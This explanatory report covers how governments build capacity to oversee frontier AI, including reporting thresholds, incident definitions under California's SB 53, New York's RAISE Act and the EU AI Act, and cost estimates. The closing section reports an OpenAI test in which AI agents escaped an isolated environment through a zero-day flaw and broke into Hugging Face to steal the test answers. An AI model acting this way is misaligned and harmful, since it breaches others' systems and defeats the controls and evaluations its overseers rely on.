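# Building government capacity to regulate frontier AI: reporting rules, whistleblower protection, model testing, hiring and lab security

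## What regulatory capacity is and where governments stand

Regulatory capacity is the information, staff, technical skill, legal powers and procedures that let a government regulate competently. Governments have little of it for the most advanced AI systems, and the companies that build those systems know far more about them than any public official does. A frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, chooses the training data, watches the model's abilities grow, tests it before outsiders can use it and decides how much of this to disclose. Officials mostly see the finished product and what the company publishes about it.

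As of 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had not assessed the country's AI sector since 1994, according to *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation. BIS is the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls and surveys defence-related industries.

Developers may not know what their models can do either, because a model can have abilities its makers did not expect. When they do discover something, the law may give them no reason to tell anyone. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that a program's makers do not know about and so have not fixed. In *Radical Optionality*, an essay on how governments should prepare for advanced AI, Winter and Bullock (2026) point out that a company could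 probably have legally released a similarly capable model to the public without warning.

Laws also change more slowly than models do, a mismatch that legal scholars call the pacing problem. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared. The proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, so legislators had to add them during negotiations. Winter and Bullock estimate that governments also need years to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and draft flexible legal powers.

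Regulatory capacity is separate from the substantive rules it serves, which govern what companies may build or release. Examples of such rules are a ban on some kinds of AI research and a licensing scheme that keeps every model off the market until its developer proves it safe. A government can build capacity without adopting any substantive rules, and it can ban dangerous models without having staff who can identify them.

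Laws differ in which companies they count as frontier developers. They usually aim to cover the most capable models while sparing startups the cost of compliance. Early attempts relied on a compute threshold, meaning that a rule applied to a model if its training used more than a set amount of computation. Few companies tend to be covered. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule BIS proposed in 2024 would cover roughly five.

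### Publishing and reporting

Most of the significant AI safety laws so far require companies to disclose information, through either transparency or reporting requirements. A transparency requirement obliges companies to publish information. California's SB 53, for example, makes frontier developers publish their policies for managing catastrophic risks. Under a reporting requirement, companies give information to a government body, which may keep it confidential. The BIS proposal, for example, would have required companies building the most advanced systems to send the bureau the results of their internal safety evaluations and a description of the physical and digital security protecting their models.

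When a company publishes a document, academics, rival firms, journalists and advocacy groups can all scrutinize it at no cost to the taxpayer. But a company that publishes its trade secrets (information that is valuable because it is secret, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect) loses them, and nobody should publish working instructions for a cyberattack. A confidential report can include both kinds of information, but only the agency reads it, so its usefulness depends on how competent the agency is. Winter and Bullock therefore want governments to use confidential reports for the sensitive detail and publication for whatever a company can reveal without competitive harm.

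They also think reporting places almost no burden on companies. They estimate that the BIS rule would have required each company to send one email every few months. That estimate leaves out the work of running the evaluations and documenting the defences to be reported. Still, frontier developers were already doing much of this work, and none of those the rule would have covered objected to the basic idea when BIS asked for comments. OpenAI and Anthropic did ask for changes to what they would report and how often, and they stressed that the government had to handle the material securely.

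### Five tools that depend on one another

Governments have five main tools for building capacity:

- Information-gathering powers let an agency obtain documents, test results and accounts of accidents from developers.
- Whistleblower protection shields employees who disclose a danger from retaliation, which can mean dismissal, demotion or a lawsuit.
- Testing gives officials their own measurements of what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold, ideally through pre-deployment evaluation, before the public can use it.
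- Hiring brings in people who understand the technology well enough to do all this.
- Lab security protects a developer's research secrets and its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever copies the weights can run the model.

None of these measures does much alone. A report is useless to an office where nobody can interpret it. Suppose a developer reports that its red team, a group of testers who try to make the model misbehave, found nothing alarming. Only a reader with experience of such tests would know to ask how long the team had, what tools it used and whether it tested the version the company means to release. Winter and Bullock would leave confidential reporting to the federal government because American states generally lack the means to process such material securely or make use of it. Whistleblowers also need someone competent to report to. An agency that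 cannot run its own tests has to take the company's word, however skilled its staff are at reading reports. Bullock (2026) puts hiring and keeping talented staff first among the direct ways to build capacity.

The need for secrecy also links these tools. A government that tests a model as good as Mythos at finding software flaws may end up with a list of unpatched flaws, and a leak would expose that list to criminals and hostile states. If the testers receive the model's weights, there is one more place to steal them from. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Donald Trump signed in June 2026, makes federal access to unreleased models subject to safeguards for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, and against leaks by insiders.

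Weak security at the developer can undermine the other regulatory measures. Thieves who obtain a model's weights can run it anywhere and try to remove its safeguards. The tests and reports that officials have collected then describe a system that its developer no longer controls. Officials cannot judge that risk unless companies tell them how they protect the weights, so overseeing lab security requires the authority to ask for that information.

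Winter and Bullock argue that an agency that starts collecting companies' confidential information early will learn to store, analyse and share it safely, whereas one that starts in an emergency will make worse decisions and handle the information more carelessly. They base this on legal scholarship and common sense, and cite no data comparing agencies that started early with those that started late. The argument is still plausible, and it gives companies their own reason to want a competent agency.

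### The three main public bodies

In the United States, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a unit of the Commerce Department, evaluates advanced models for safety and capabilities (Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and took its present name in autumn 2026.

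The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in 2025. It tests frontier models before release, shares results with its American counterpart, CAISI, and has run some evaluations jointly with it. Its budget is about eight times CAISI's $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act. It has a statute to enforce, whereas the American and British bodies started as testing and research centres that relied on developers' cooperation.

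The "Super Intelligence" in CAISSI's name is the US administration's term for all AI, whereas most people in the field use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond the human. On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the new term instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that it covers everything within the existing statutory definition of AI, which includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals set by people, such as a film recommender. The order did not change existing statutes, regulations or contracts, but it started work on a new legal definition. Some agencies were still writing "AI" in December, as Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal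 agencies*, even though Trump has called anyone who does not use the new term "the enemy".

### From 2023 to December 2026

Over these three years, the US federal government went from requiring reports to relying on voluntary cooperation, while the European Union and two US states passed binding laws.

- October 30, 2023: President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War that lets the president collect information from industry for national defence. Developers of the most powerful models had to tell the Commerce Department how they trained and secured them, who held the weights and how the models fared in red-team tests. The department announced on social media that the duty would apply by January 29, 2024. BIS proposed its formal rule that September. Some conservatives objected that the Act gave no legal basis for such reports.
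- August 1, 2024: the EU AI Act entered into force. Its duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply a year later, and a Code of Practice spells out what those providers should document and report.
- January 20, 2025: Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office. The BIS rule, still only a proposal, lapsed with it.
- September 29, 2025: Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.
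- December 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act, which, like SB 53, consists mainly of transparency requirements. In the same month Trump signed an order against what the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes as inconsistent and costly state rules.
- June 2, 2026: Trump signed Executive Order 14409, under which developers may volunteer their most capable models for government review before release. The order rules out using that process as a basis for mandatory licensing.
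- September 29, 2026: Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how well the voluntary arrangements work. More than three months after the June order, the administration had not published the framework for reviewing models. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies asked Trump to release it (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). By early November, the administration had also not explained how it would monitor what the companies do under the accord, ABC News reported, and CAISSI had stopped publishing its research.

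## Deciding how much capacity to build before the risks are clear

Governments must decide how much to spend on regulatory capacity before they know whether they will need it. Winter and Bullock want them to spend heavily now while holding back substantive rules, a strategy they call "radical optionality" because it keeps as many options open as possible. They start from four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that someone will develop transformative AI within ten years. By this they mean AI that sets off a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution.
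2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what good and harm they will bring, or how society can best get the one without the other.
3. A technology this powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will sooner or later require some government oversight.
4. Building the institutions for that oversight takes years, so governments cannot wait until the technology arrives.

They leave it to others to defend the first assumption. In a shorter version from July 2026, Bullock asks readers to accept only that there is a small chance of such systems within about 15 years.

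The advice to hold back rules rests on the second assumption. Winter and Bullock argue that governments are bad at foreseeing technology and that early rules are hard to undo. They cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which Congress passed to deal with home taping and which the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. The federal government largely left the early internet alone, with better results. Two cases picked in hindsight are weak evidence for a general rule, but technology is hard to predict.

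The advice to start building now rests on the fourth assumption. Institutions also tend to react late to exponential growth. For more than a decade, the International Energy Agency kept predicting that the growth of solar power would level off, but growth continued at roughly 25% a year.

A reader can take one piece of advice and reject the other, and the main rival views do roughly that.

### Leaving it to the market

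Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the libertarian R Street Institute, has long argued for "permissionless innovation". In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), he wrote that lawmakers must choose whether innovators, by default, need permission first or may go ahead without it. *The high price of regulating AI*, an article on the institute's site, summarizes his view that experiments should proceed unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and that targeted laws should deal with specific abuses.

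*The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes such control mainly on the grounds that markets discover things that planners cannot know. Firms try out competing ideas, most fail, and the failures show which ideas work. If the government owned or steered AI companies, the paper argues, officials would have to pick which firms and technical designs deserved support.

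Winter and Bullock themselves offer a strong precedent for this view in nuclear power. Regulation made it too expensive to compete, and they think the resulting air pollution from other fuels has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people. But the same physics also produced nuclear weapons, which almost nobody wants sold on a free market.

Thierer mostly objects to government control, and he accepts rules that apply to every industry alike. Applying his own test also requires some capacity, because an official who knows nothing about frontier models cannot recognise a concrete, near-term threat from one. Libertarians also worry that a government with new regulatory capacity will start to see problems that seem to call for using it, which is an objection to capacity itself.

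Dean Ball, the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, thinks superintelligence will very likely arrive in under 20 years, but he still prefers to wait before acting. He told Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, in an interview released in December 2025, that democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive", with the government responding to the public's impulses. He also fears that early action would lock society into a bad arrangement and bring about the outcome it was meant to prevent. That is a good reason to hesitate over a licensing statute, but a much weaker reason not to hire fifty engineers, because a government can let them go.

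### Licensing, a pause or a ban

Advocates of precaution start from how governments treat other dangerous products. An article in Lawfare, written soon after President Biden's 2023 order, pointed out that constructing an apartment building involves more public oversight than building a frontier model. *Keep The Future Human* sets out a stricter standard for autonomous systems. Developers would have to estimate the probability of failure and justify the estimate, as engineers do in other safety-critical fields. The essay concedes that reducing that probability to near zero may require quite different kinds of AI, so a strict version of this rule could keep current AI off the market.

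The argument is stronger because the possible loss is so large. If the worst outcome is human extinction, even a small probability of it may outweigh a large and likely benefit. Winter and Bullock accept this logic but doubt that it favours restriction. They say that research would continue in authoritarian states and that powerful AI might itself prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war.

On September 23, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that goes further than licensing: it would ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

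The bill would also pause other advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including the OpenAI safety researcher Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

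Sanders and Casar take the slowness of institutions as seriously as Winter and Bullock do, but they would stop development until the regulator is ready. Under radical optionality, development continues and the regulator may not be ready in time.

Thierer and Nicholas Thielman, in *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), object that a pause would have no set length and would interrupt a projected $10.3 trillion of investment in AI between 2025 and 2032. It would also bind only American developers unless other countries joined. Sanders wants the government to seek other countries' cooperation, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

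The bill has little chance of passing soon, and Cappelletti thought it unlikely to get through a Republican-controlled Congress. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) pointed out in November that members of the newly elected Congress have shown more interest in strict rules, but that any law would have to survive the veto of a president who prefers light regulation. Winter and Bullock therefore urge people who want strict rules to support building government capacity in the meantime. This is sound advice even for supporters of a ban, since someone in government has to work out which systems it covers.

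### Private regulators under public supervision

Other proposals would move most of the technical work out of government. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, distrusts a single public regulator because it would depend on the companies for its knowledge and so tend to defer to them. Schools, hospitals, law firms and media companies threatened by AI would also lobby it to slow the technology down. Congress might underfund it too, as Ball thinks it has underfunded BIS, which uses outdated computer systems to enforce export controls on AI chips even though those controls are popular.

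In Ball's scheme, a government commission licenses several private bodies, each with its own safety and security standards. Developers may choose to seek certification from one of these bodies, which then audits them once a year. In return, people harmed by a user's misuse of a certified model cannot sue the developer for damages, unless the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. To deter developers from choosing the most lenient body, the commission can revoke a negligent body's licence, which ends the legal protection of every developer that body certified.

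*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes a compulsory version. (Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which such a scheme would regulate.) The government sets the outcome, such as high confidence that a model will not help terrorists make biological weapons. Each developer must hire a licensed private regulator, and the regulators compete to reach that outcome cheaply. Hadfield and Clark expect this competition to attract investors and engineers to AI testing, which they think public agencies are poorly suited to developing.

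Winter and Bullock like the basic idea but reply that private regulators need a competent public supervisor. Hadfield and Clark agree, citing the credit-rating agencies, which had no formal government oversight before the 2008 financial crisis, and the underfunded federal oversight of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes. In their biological weapons example, a public panel of experts has to judge what counts as "high confidence" and which attacks on a model are state of the art. Ball's worry about money also applies to his own commission, because the same Congress would fund it.

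Such a market would also be awkward at the frontier, where there are few developers. Hadfield and Clark hope to make supervision easier by having officials watch five or ten regulators instead of, for example, a thousand companies. But if a rule covers only about five developers, as the BIS proposal would have, supervision becomes little or no easier. Hadfield and Clark also admit that two or three developers could not support several competing regulators. Private testers may well be better than public ones, but officials would still need the ability to judge their work.

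### A worked example

A simple calculation shows what the case for building capacity depends on. All the numbers here are invented.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a government will urgently have to regulate frontier AI within five years. Suppose also that, if this happens, a prepared government would save society $10 billion compared with an unprepared one, by acting sooner and making fewer mistakes. If building the capacity costs $0.5 billion, the expected saving is 20% of $10 billion, or $2 billion, and the expected gain after costs is $1.5 billion.

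Now add the danger that officials misuse the capacity or regulate too early, at a cost of $15 billion. If having the capacity makes this more likely by *q*, the full sum is:

expected gain = (0.20 × $10 billion) − $0.5 billion − (*q* × $15 billion)

The gain falls to zero when *q* reaches 10 percentage points. Beyond that, the government would do better not to build.

The table shows the gain when one input changes and the others stay put, leaving misuse aside.

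| Input | Starting value | Gain if halved | Gain if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of urgent need | 20% | $0.5 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Saving from preparation | $10 billion | $0.5 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Cost of capacity | $0.5 billion | $1.75 billion | $1.0 billion |

The result is most sensitive to *q*, the risk of misuse. Each extra percentage point of *q* lowers the result by $150 million, while each extra point on the chance of an emergency raises it by only $100 million. The chance of an emergency and the saving matter equally, because the calculation multiplies them. The budget matters least, although legislatures argue about it most. Nobody has measured *q* for AI, and two people who agree about everything else will reach opposite conclusions if one thinks new powers raise the risk of misuse by two percentage points and the other thinks they raise it by 15.

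Some regulatory tools are probably riskier than others. A team that can only test models gives a government fewer ways to do harm than an agency that can block a release. This favours building the less risky tools first, which is close to what Winter and Bullock recommend.

### Is almost any spending justified?

Winter and Bullock go much further than this example and want governments to spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on keeping options open. They write that even if a measure has a 95% chance of being wasted, a 5% chance of some positive impact on the most important invention in history would justify it a thousand times over.

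In the example above, a 5% chance of saving $10 billion is worth $0.5 billion, which only equals the cost of the capacity. To justify that cost a thousand times over, preparation would have to save $10 trillion when it worked, about as much as the whole projected AI build-out that Thierer and Thielman cite.

Savings of that size are conceivable if AI rivals the industrial revolution. But a programme should be judged only by the difference it makes, and "some positive impact" on a very important event can still be small. The same reasoning would justify almost any project with a faint connection to transformative AI, including projects that compete for the same experts. Winter and Bullock describe those experts as scarce, so beyond some point more money will mostly raise salaries. Political capital is also limited, and a legislator who uses it on a testing centre may have none left for whistleblower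 protection.

The argument does hold at the scale of present budgets. With a 5% chance of success, CAISI's budget of $10 million a year would pay for itself if success saved $200 million, a modest estimate of what preventing one serious cyberattack would save. A government could multiply that budget many times before the argument became doubtful.

### Is the burden on companies negligible?

Winter and Bullock also say their measures would place only a negligible burden on companies, but they qualify this when they discuss specific measures. They call the burden of outside audits "fairly minimal", provided the rules are well designed and protect trade secrets. They accept that onerous reporting could harm innovation and that very broad whistleblower protection could help employees steal secrets. Bullock later made the weaker claim that governments can improve security without "any significant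 cost to innovation".

The burden may also grow. Ball warns that a rule with a fixed threshold may cover five rich companies today and many smaller ones in a few years, because frontier models soon become ordinary. Duties from several governments can also add up. In *Testimony, Hearing on "AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership"*, Thierer told a House subcommittee in 2025 that American developers risked being squeezed between European regulation and state mandates. If a developer had to hold back a finished model while officials tested it, the delay could cost it more than the paperwork.

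Measured compliance costs are a better guide to the burden on companies than verbal descriptions. But the case for building capacity does not require that burden to be negligible, so Winter and Bullock make a stronger claim than they need to. Suppose five companies each spent $20 million a year on compliance for five years. That would add $0.5 billion to the costs in the example and cut the expected gain from $1.5 billion to $1 billion. With no misuse, the burden would have to reach $60 million per company per year to eliminate the gain.

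### If advanced AI is already here

Radical optionality is a plan for the time before transformative AI, and that time may be short or over. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released its model Astra. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, Axios reported. The term usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Even if Brockman is right, transformative AI may not have arrived, because Winter and Bullock define it by its effect on society, and a model can reach human ability before it changes the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution.

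But if the transition has begun, the first assumption needs no defence and the third becomes hard to dispute. The second becomes somewhat weaker, since officials can study current systems, though they still cannot foresee the next ones. The fourth becomes a problem for Winter and Bullock, because capacity that takes years to build will arrive late.

Suppose that the emergency in the worked example is equally likely in each of the five years, at 4 percentage points a year, and that capacity is useless until the end of its third year. A government that starts today is ready only for the last two years, when the chance of an emergency is 8%. Its expected gain falls from $1.5 billion to $0.3 billion, and an added misuse risk of two percentage points would cancel that gain. If the government starts a year later, it has an expected loss of $0.1 billion. Capacity that stays useful after the fifth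 year would improve all these figures, but delay would still be costly.

The case for holding back substantive rules is weakened more. Waiting makes sense while a government can expect to learn more before it has to act. Once people are exposed to a serious danger, every month spent learning prolongs their exposure. Winter and Bullock concede that preparation may no longer be enough if transformative AI is imminent and dire risks to public safety are appearing. They do not say what evidence would establish that this point has been reached or who should decide. Bullock admits that he cannot promise agreement on it.

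A legislature can partly address this problem by passing a conditional rule now that takes effect only if a specified event happens. For example, a developer might have to secure a model's weights once the model can help an amateur make a biological weapon. Winter and Bullock include such rules among their proposals. Passing a rule early lets legislators debate the trigger before an emergency instead of during one, but the government still needs testers who can tell when a model has reached it.

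The trigger also has to be precise. Sanders and Casar's definition of superintelligence includes any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks. If Brockman is right about Astra, their ban might apply on its first day to a model that OpenAI has already released, before the department meant to oversee advanced AI has hired anyone.

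## Deciding who must report, what and how fast

Lawmakers can decide which companies must report based on how much computing power went into a model, how much its training cost, how much its developer earns or what the model can do.

### Who must report

Most laws start with computing power, because a developer can calculate it before training begins. Under the rule BIS proposed in the Federal Register (2024), a company would have had to notify the bureau if it was training, or planned to train within six months, a model using more than 10^26 operations (single calculations, such as additions). Anyone who acquired a computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second would also have had to notify the bureau. At full theoretical speed, a cluster of that size would reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days.

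BIS wrote that its threshold for models exceeded "all or virtually all models in use" at the time. It counted between zero and 15 companies above its thresholds. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and New York's RAISE Act also use 10^26, and both include the computing a developer later uses to refine the model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 poses "systemic risk", which places it under the strictest duties for such models.

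Any fixed threshold eventually goes out of date. SB 1047, a Californian safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, one of the best reasoning models of its time. Winter and Bullock point out that the final training run of R1's base model apparently cost less than $6 million, so the bill's threshold would have been obsolete within months. That figure understates the full cost of R1, since it leaves out earlier experiments, salaries and the further training that turned the base model into R1. But the American and European compute thresholds would have missed the model too, since DeepSeek's published figures imply about 3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a thirtieth of the American threshold and a third of the European one.

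Ball warns that a fixed threshold can also end up catching smaller companies, and SB 53 addresses this with a revenue test. Its heavier duties fall only on "large frontier developers", which had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. An earlier draft put the figure at $100 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Revenue is easy to check but a poor guide to danger. A laboratory with billions from investors and nothing yet to sell would count as small. It would still have to report incidents, but only large developers face a penalty for failing to do so. New York's law has the same gap.

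A capability test would target the danger directly, but somebody would have to examine the model before anyone knew whether the rule applied, and a developer that examines its own model gains from a low score. BIS defined the models it wanted to know about partly by their abilities, such as helping non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, but it made the duty to notify depend on computing alone.

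Winter and Bullock would let an agency set the definition, because an agency can update it faster than a legislature can. They concede that agencies answer less directly to voters, and suggest narrow powers and close oversight as a partial remedy. California's lawmakers kept control of the definitions by removing a clause in SB 53 that would have let the attorney general adjust them. From January 1, 2027, the state's Department of Technology will recommend changes every year, and the legislature will decide on them. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can check that it does. New York delegated more power by letting a new office in its Department of Financial Services make rules, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

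### What they report

The BIS rule would have been the broadest. After each notification, the bureau would have sent the company questions about the topics in President Biden's 2023 order, from training plans to red-team results. BIS was especially interested in whether a model could copy itself, find and exploit software flaws, or help terrorists obtain biological weapons. It could also have asked about anything else related to safety or national security.

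California requires large developers to make most of this information public. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, at each release, a summary of its risk assessments. The state receives, in confidence, accounts of incidents and summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from a company's internal use of its models.

Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that internal use matters because developers are usually the first to use their own models, often with fewer safeguards than customers get. They also warn that requiring companies to report assessments gives them a reason to do fewer or weaker ones, unless the law sets a minimum. SB 53 partly guards against this by requiring a company to explain in its published framework how it assesses risks from internal use, and then to follow that framework,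 although the company writes the framework itself.

The definition of an incident is narrow. SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property in a single event;
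- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

If a spy copies the weights of the most capable model in California, the developer therefore doesn't have to report it unless someone is hurt. The San Francisco Public Press reported that the legislature weakened the duty to report hacking before it passed the bill. New York copied the four categories word for word, and Illinois's SB 315 also uses them.

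The EU AI Act covers more. Providers of models with systemic risk must report "serious incidents" and possible corrective measures to the European AI Office. Companies that sign the Code of Practice, as a way to show that they comply with the Act, also agree to write a safety framework and a report on each model, some of which they send to the office.

### How often and how fast

Reports can be due on fixed dates or after a specific event. BIS chose fixed dates. Companies would have had to submit notifications by the 15th of January, April, July and October, each covering the next six months. A company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting.

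Regular reports suit test results and companies' internal use of their models. Arnold and Llerena note that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has argued that regular reports save time and remove the temptation to rush an assessment before a release. A regular schedule is too slow for a dangerous incident, so California and New York also set deadlines that start when a company learns of one.

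| | BIS proposal (2024) | SB 53 | RAISE as amended | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Training run above 10^26 operations, or cluster above 10^20 a second | Model above 10^26; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Same as SB 53 | Model with systemic risk on the EU market, presumed above 10^25 |
| **Content** | Training plans, security, holders of weights, red-team results | Incidents; summaries of internal-use risk | Same, plus a statement of ownership and contacts | Serious incidents and remedies; safety framework and model reports |
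| **Deadline** | Quarterly notice; answers within 30 days | Incidents: 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger. Summaries: normally quarterly | Incidents: 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in danger. Summaries: normally quarterly | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, for example, 5 days for a cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm to health or property |
| **Recipient** | BIS | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
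| **Penalty** | Up to $10,000 or a year in prison for wilful refusal, under the Defense Production Act | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| **Enforcement** | None; never took effect | Attorney general's investigation of OpenAI | None; in force from January 1, 2027 | Power to fine since August 2, 2026; one known incident report |

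New York's deadline is stricter than California's in a second way. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that rewrote RAISE, the 72 hours begin once a company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so it cannot gain time by putting off a formal conclusion.

The fines differ far more than the duties. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the European maximum is $600 million, and California's is $1 million per violation. The European Commission gained the power to impose fines only in August 2026, along with powers to demand documents and corrective measures, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains.

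In California, the dispute so far has been over what companies promised in their own frameworks. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but also called the wording "ambiguous". A law that enforces a company's own promises gives the company a reason to write them loosely.

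### State or federal reports

Winter and Bullock would leave confidential reports to the federal government, but they accept state transparency laws as a substitute for federal ones if the states keep their requirements similar.

When Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, she wrote that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments she signed in March 2026 aligned it more closely with California's SB 53 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). A company operating in both states can now use one definition of an incident but still faces two deadlines.

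Both laws also let state officials designate a federal rule on incidents as a substitute for the state rule if it is at least as strict. A company that follows the designated federal rule then satisfies the state rule. New York also requires a copy of each federal report.

Some members of Congress want to go further and pre-empt, or override, state laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would do so for three years (Kelley (2026), *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). It would override state laws "targeting the development of AI models" and require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced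 AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). By September, Senate negotiators were working on a stronger draft that would also override state AI laws but in return would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

Supporters of pre-emption argue that companies should not have to satisfy fifty regulators on a matter of national security. That is a good reason to replace state reports with federal ones, but not to end the state duties before a federal office is ready to receive reports, because until then nobody would get any. The substitution clauses in California and New York avoid this gap by keeping the state duty in force until an equivalent exists. The drawback for companies is that state officials decide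 what counts as equivalent.

### What Washington collected in 2024

BIS collected information on frontier models through a mandatory survey, which it issued on January 26, 2024, to companies it had identified as developing or planning potentially dangerous models. A proposed rule would have turned that survey into quarterly reporting. BIS took comments on the rule until October 11 but never issued a final version. The rule therefore never took effect, although Winter and Bullock write that the federal government used to collect information under it.

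The only documented collection of information from companies is one survey. The Defense Production Act generally forbids officials to publish the answers, and outsiders do not know what the companies disclosed or whether anyone in government used it.

The legal basis was also fragile. Critics said that the Act concerns production, not restriction. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* calls that argument dubious, but notes that BIS had mostly used the Act's information-gathering power for one-off industry studies, so an indefinite reporting duty was unusual. No court had ruled on the question before Trump ended the programme by signing an order. A reporting duty in a statute would be harder to remove.

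### What a report costs

Suppose that five companies each file four reports a year and that each report takes 250 hours:

5 companies × 4 reports × 250 hours = 5,000 hours a year

That is 1,000 hours per company, or about half of one full-time job. At an assumed average of $200 an hour for engineers and lawyers, the total cost is $1 million a year, or $200,000 per company. At $500 an hour, it is $500,000 per company, or 0.1% of the revenue above which SB 53 treats a developer as large.

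BIS also estimated that reporting would take all companies together 5,000 hours a year, but it did not break the figure down. If 15 companies had to report, that total would allow only 83 hours per report.

Winter and Bullock describe the rule as one email every few months, which greatly understates the work involved. If each email took an hour to write, the five companies would spend 20 hours a year in total, but BIS expected them to spend 5,000. After the emailed notification, companies would also have 30 days to answer BIS's questions, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven to clarify a confusing one.

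Their conclusion still holds after the correction. In the earlier worked example, the burden on companies cancelled the benefit of building capacity only at $60 million per company per year, 300 times the $200,000 estimated here. Even if California, New York and the EU each required as much work as BIS, with no overlap, the total would be $800,000 per company per year. These estimates cover only reporting, so a law that also required companies to run new tests would cost them more.

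### Testing the rules on the Hugging Face breach

In mid-2026 OpenAI tested internally how well its models could attack software. Its researchers switched off the filters that normally block such work and confined the models to an isolated environment without internet access. Agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model exploited a zero-day flaw to get online. They then broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test.

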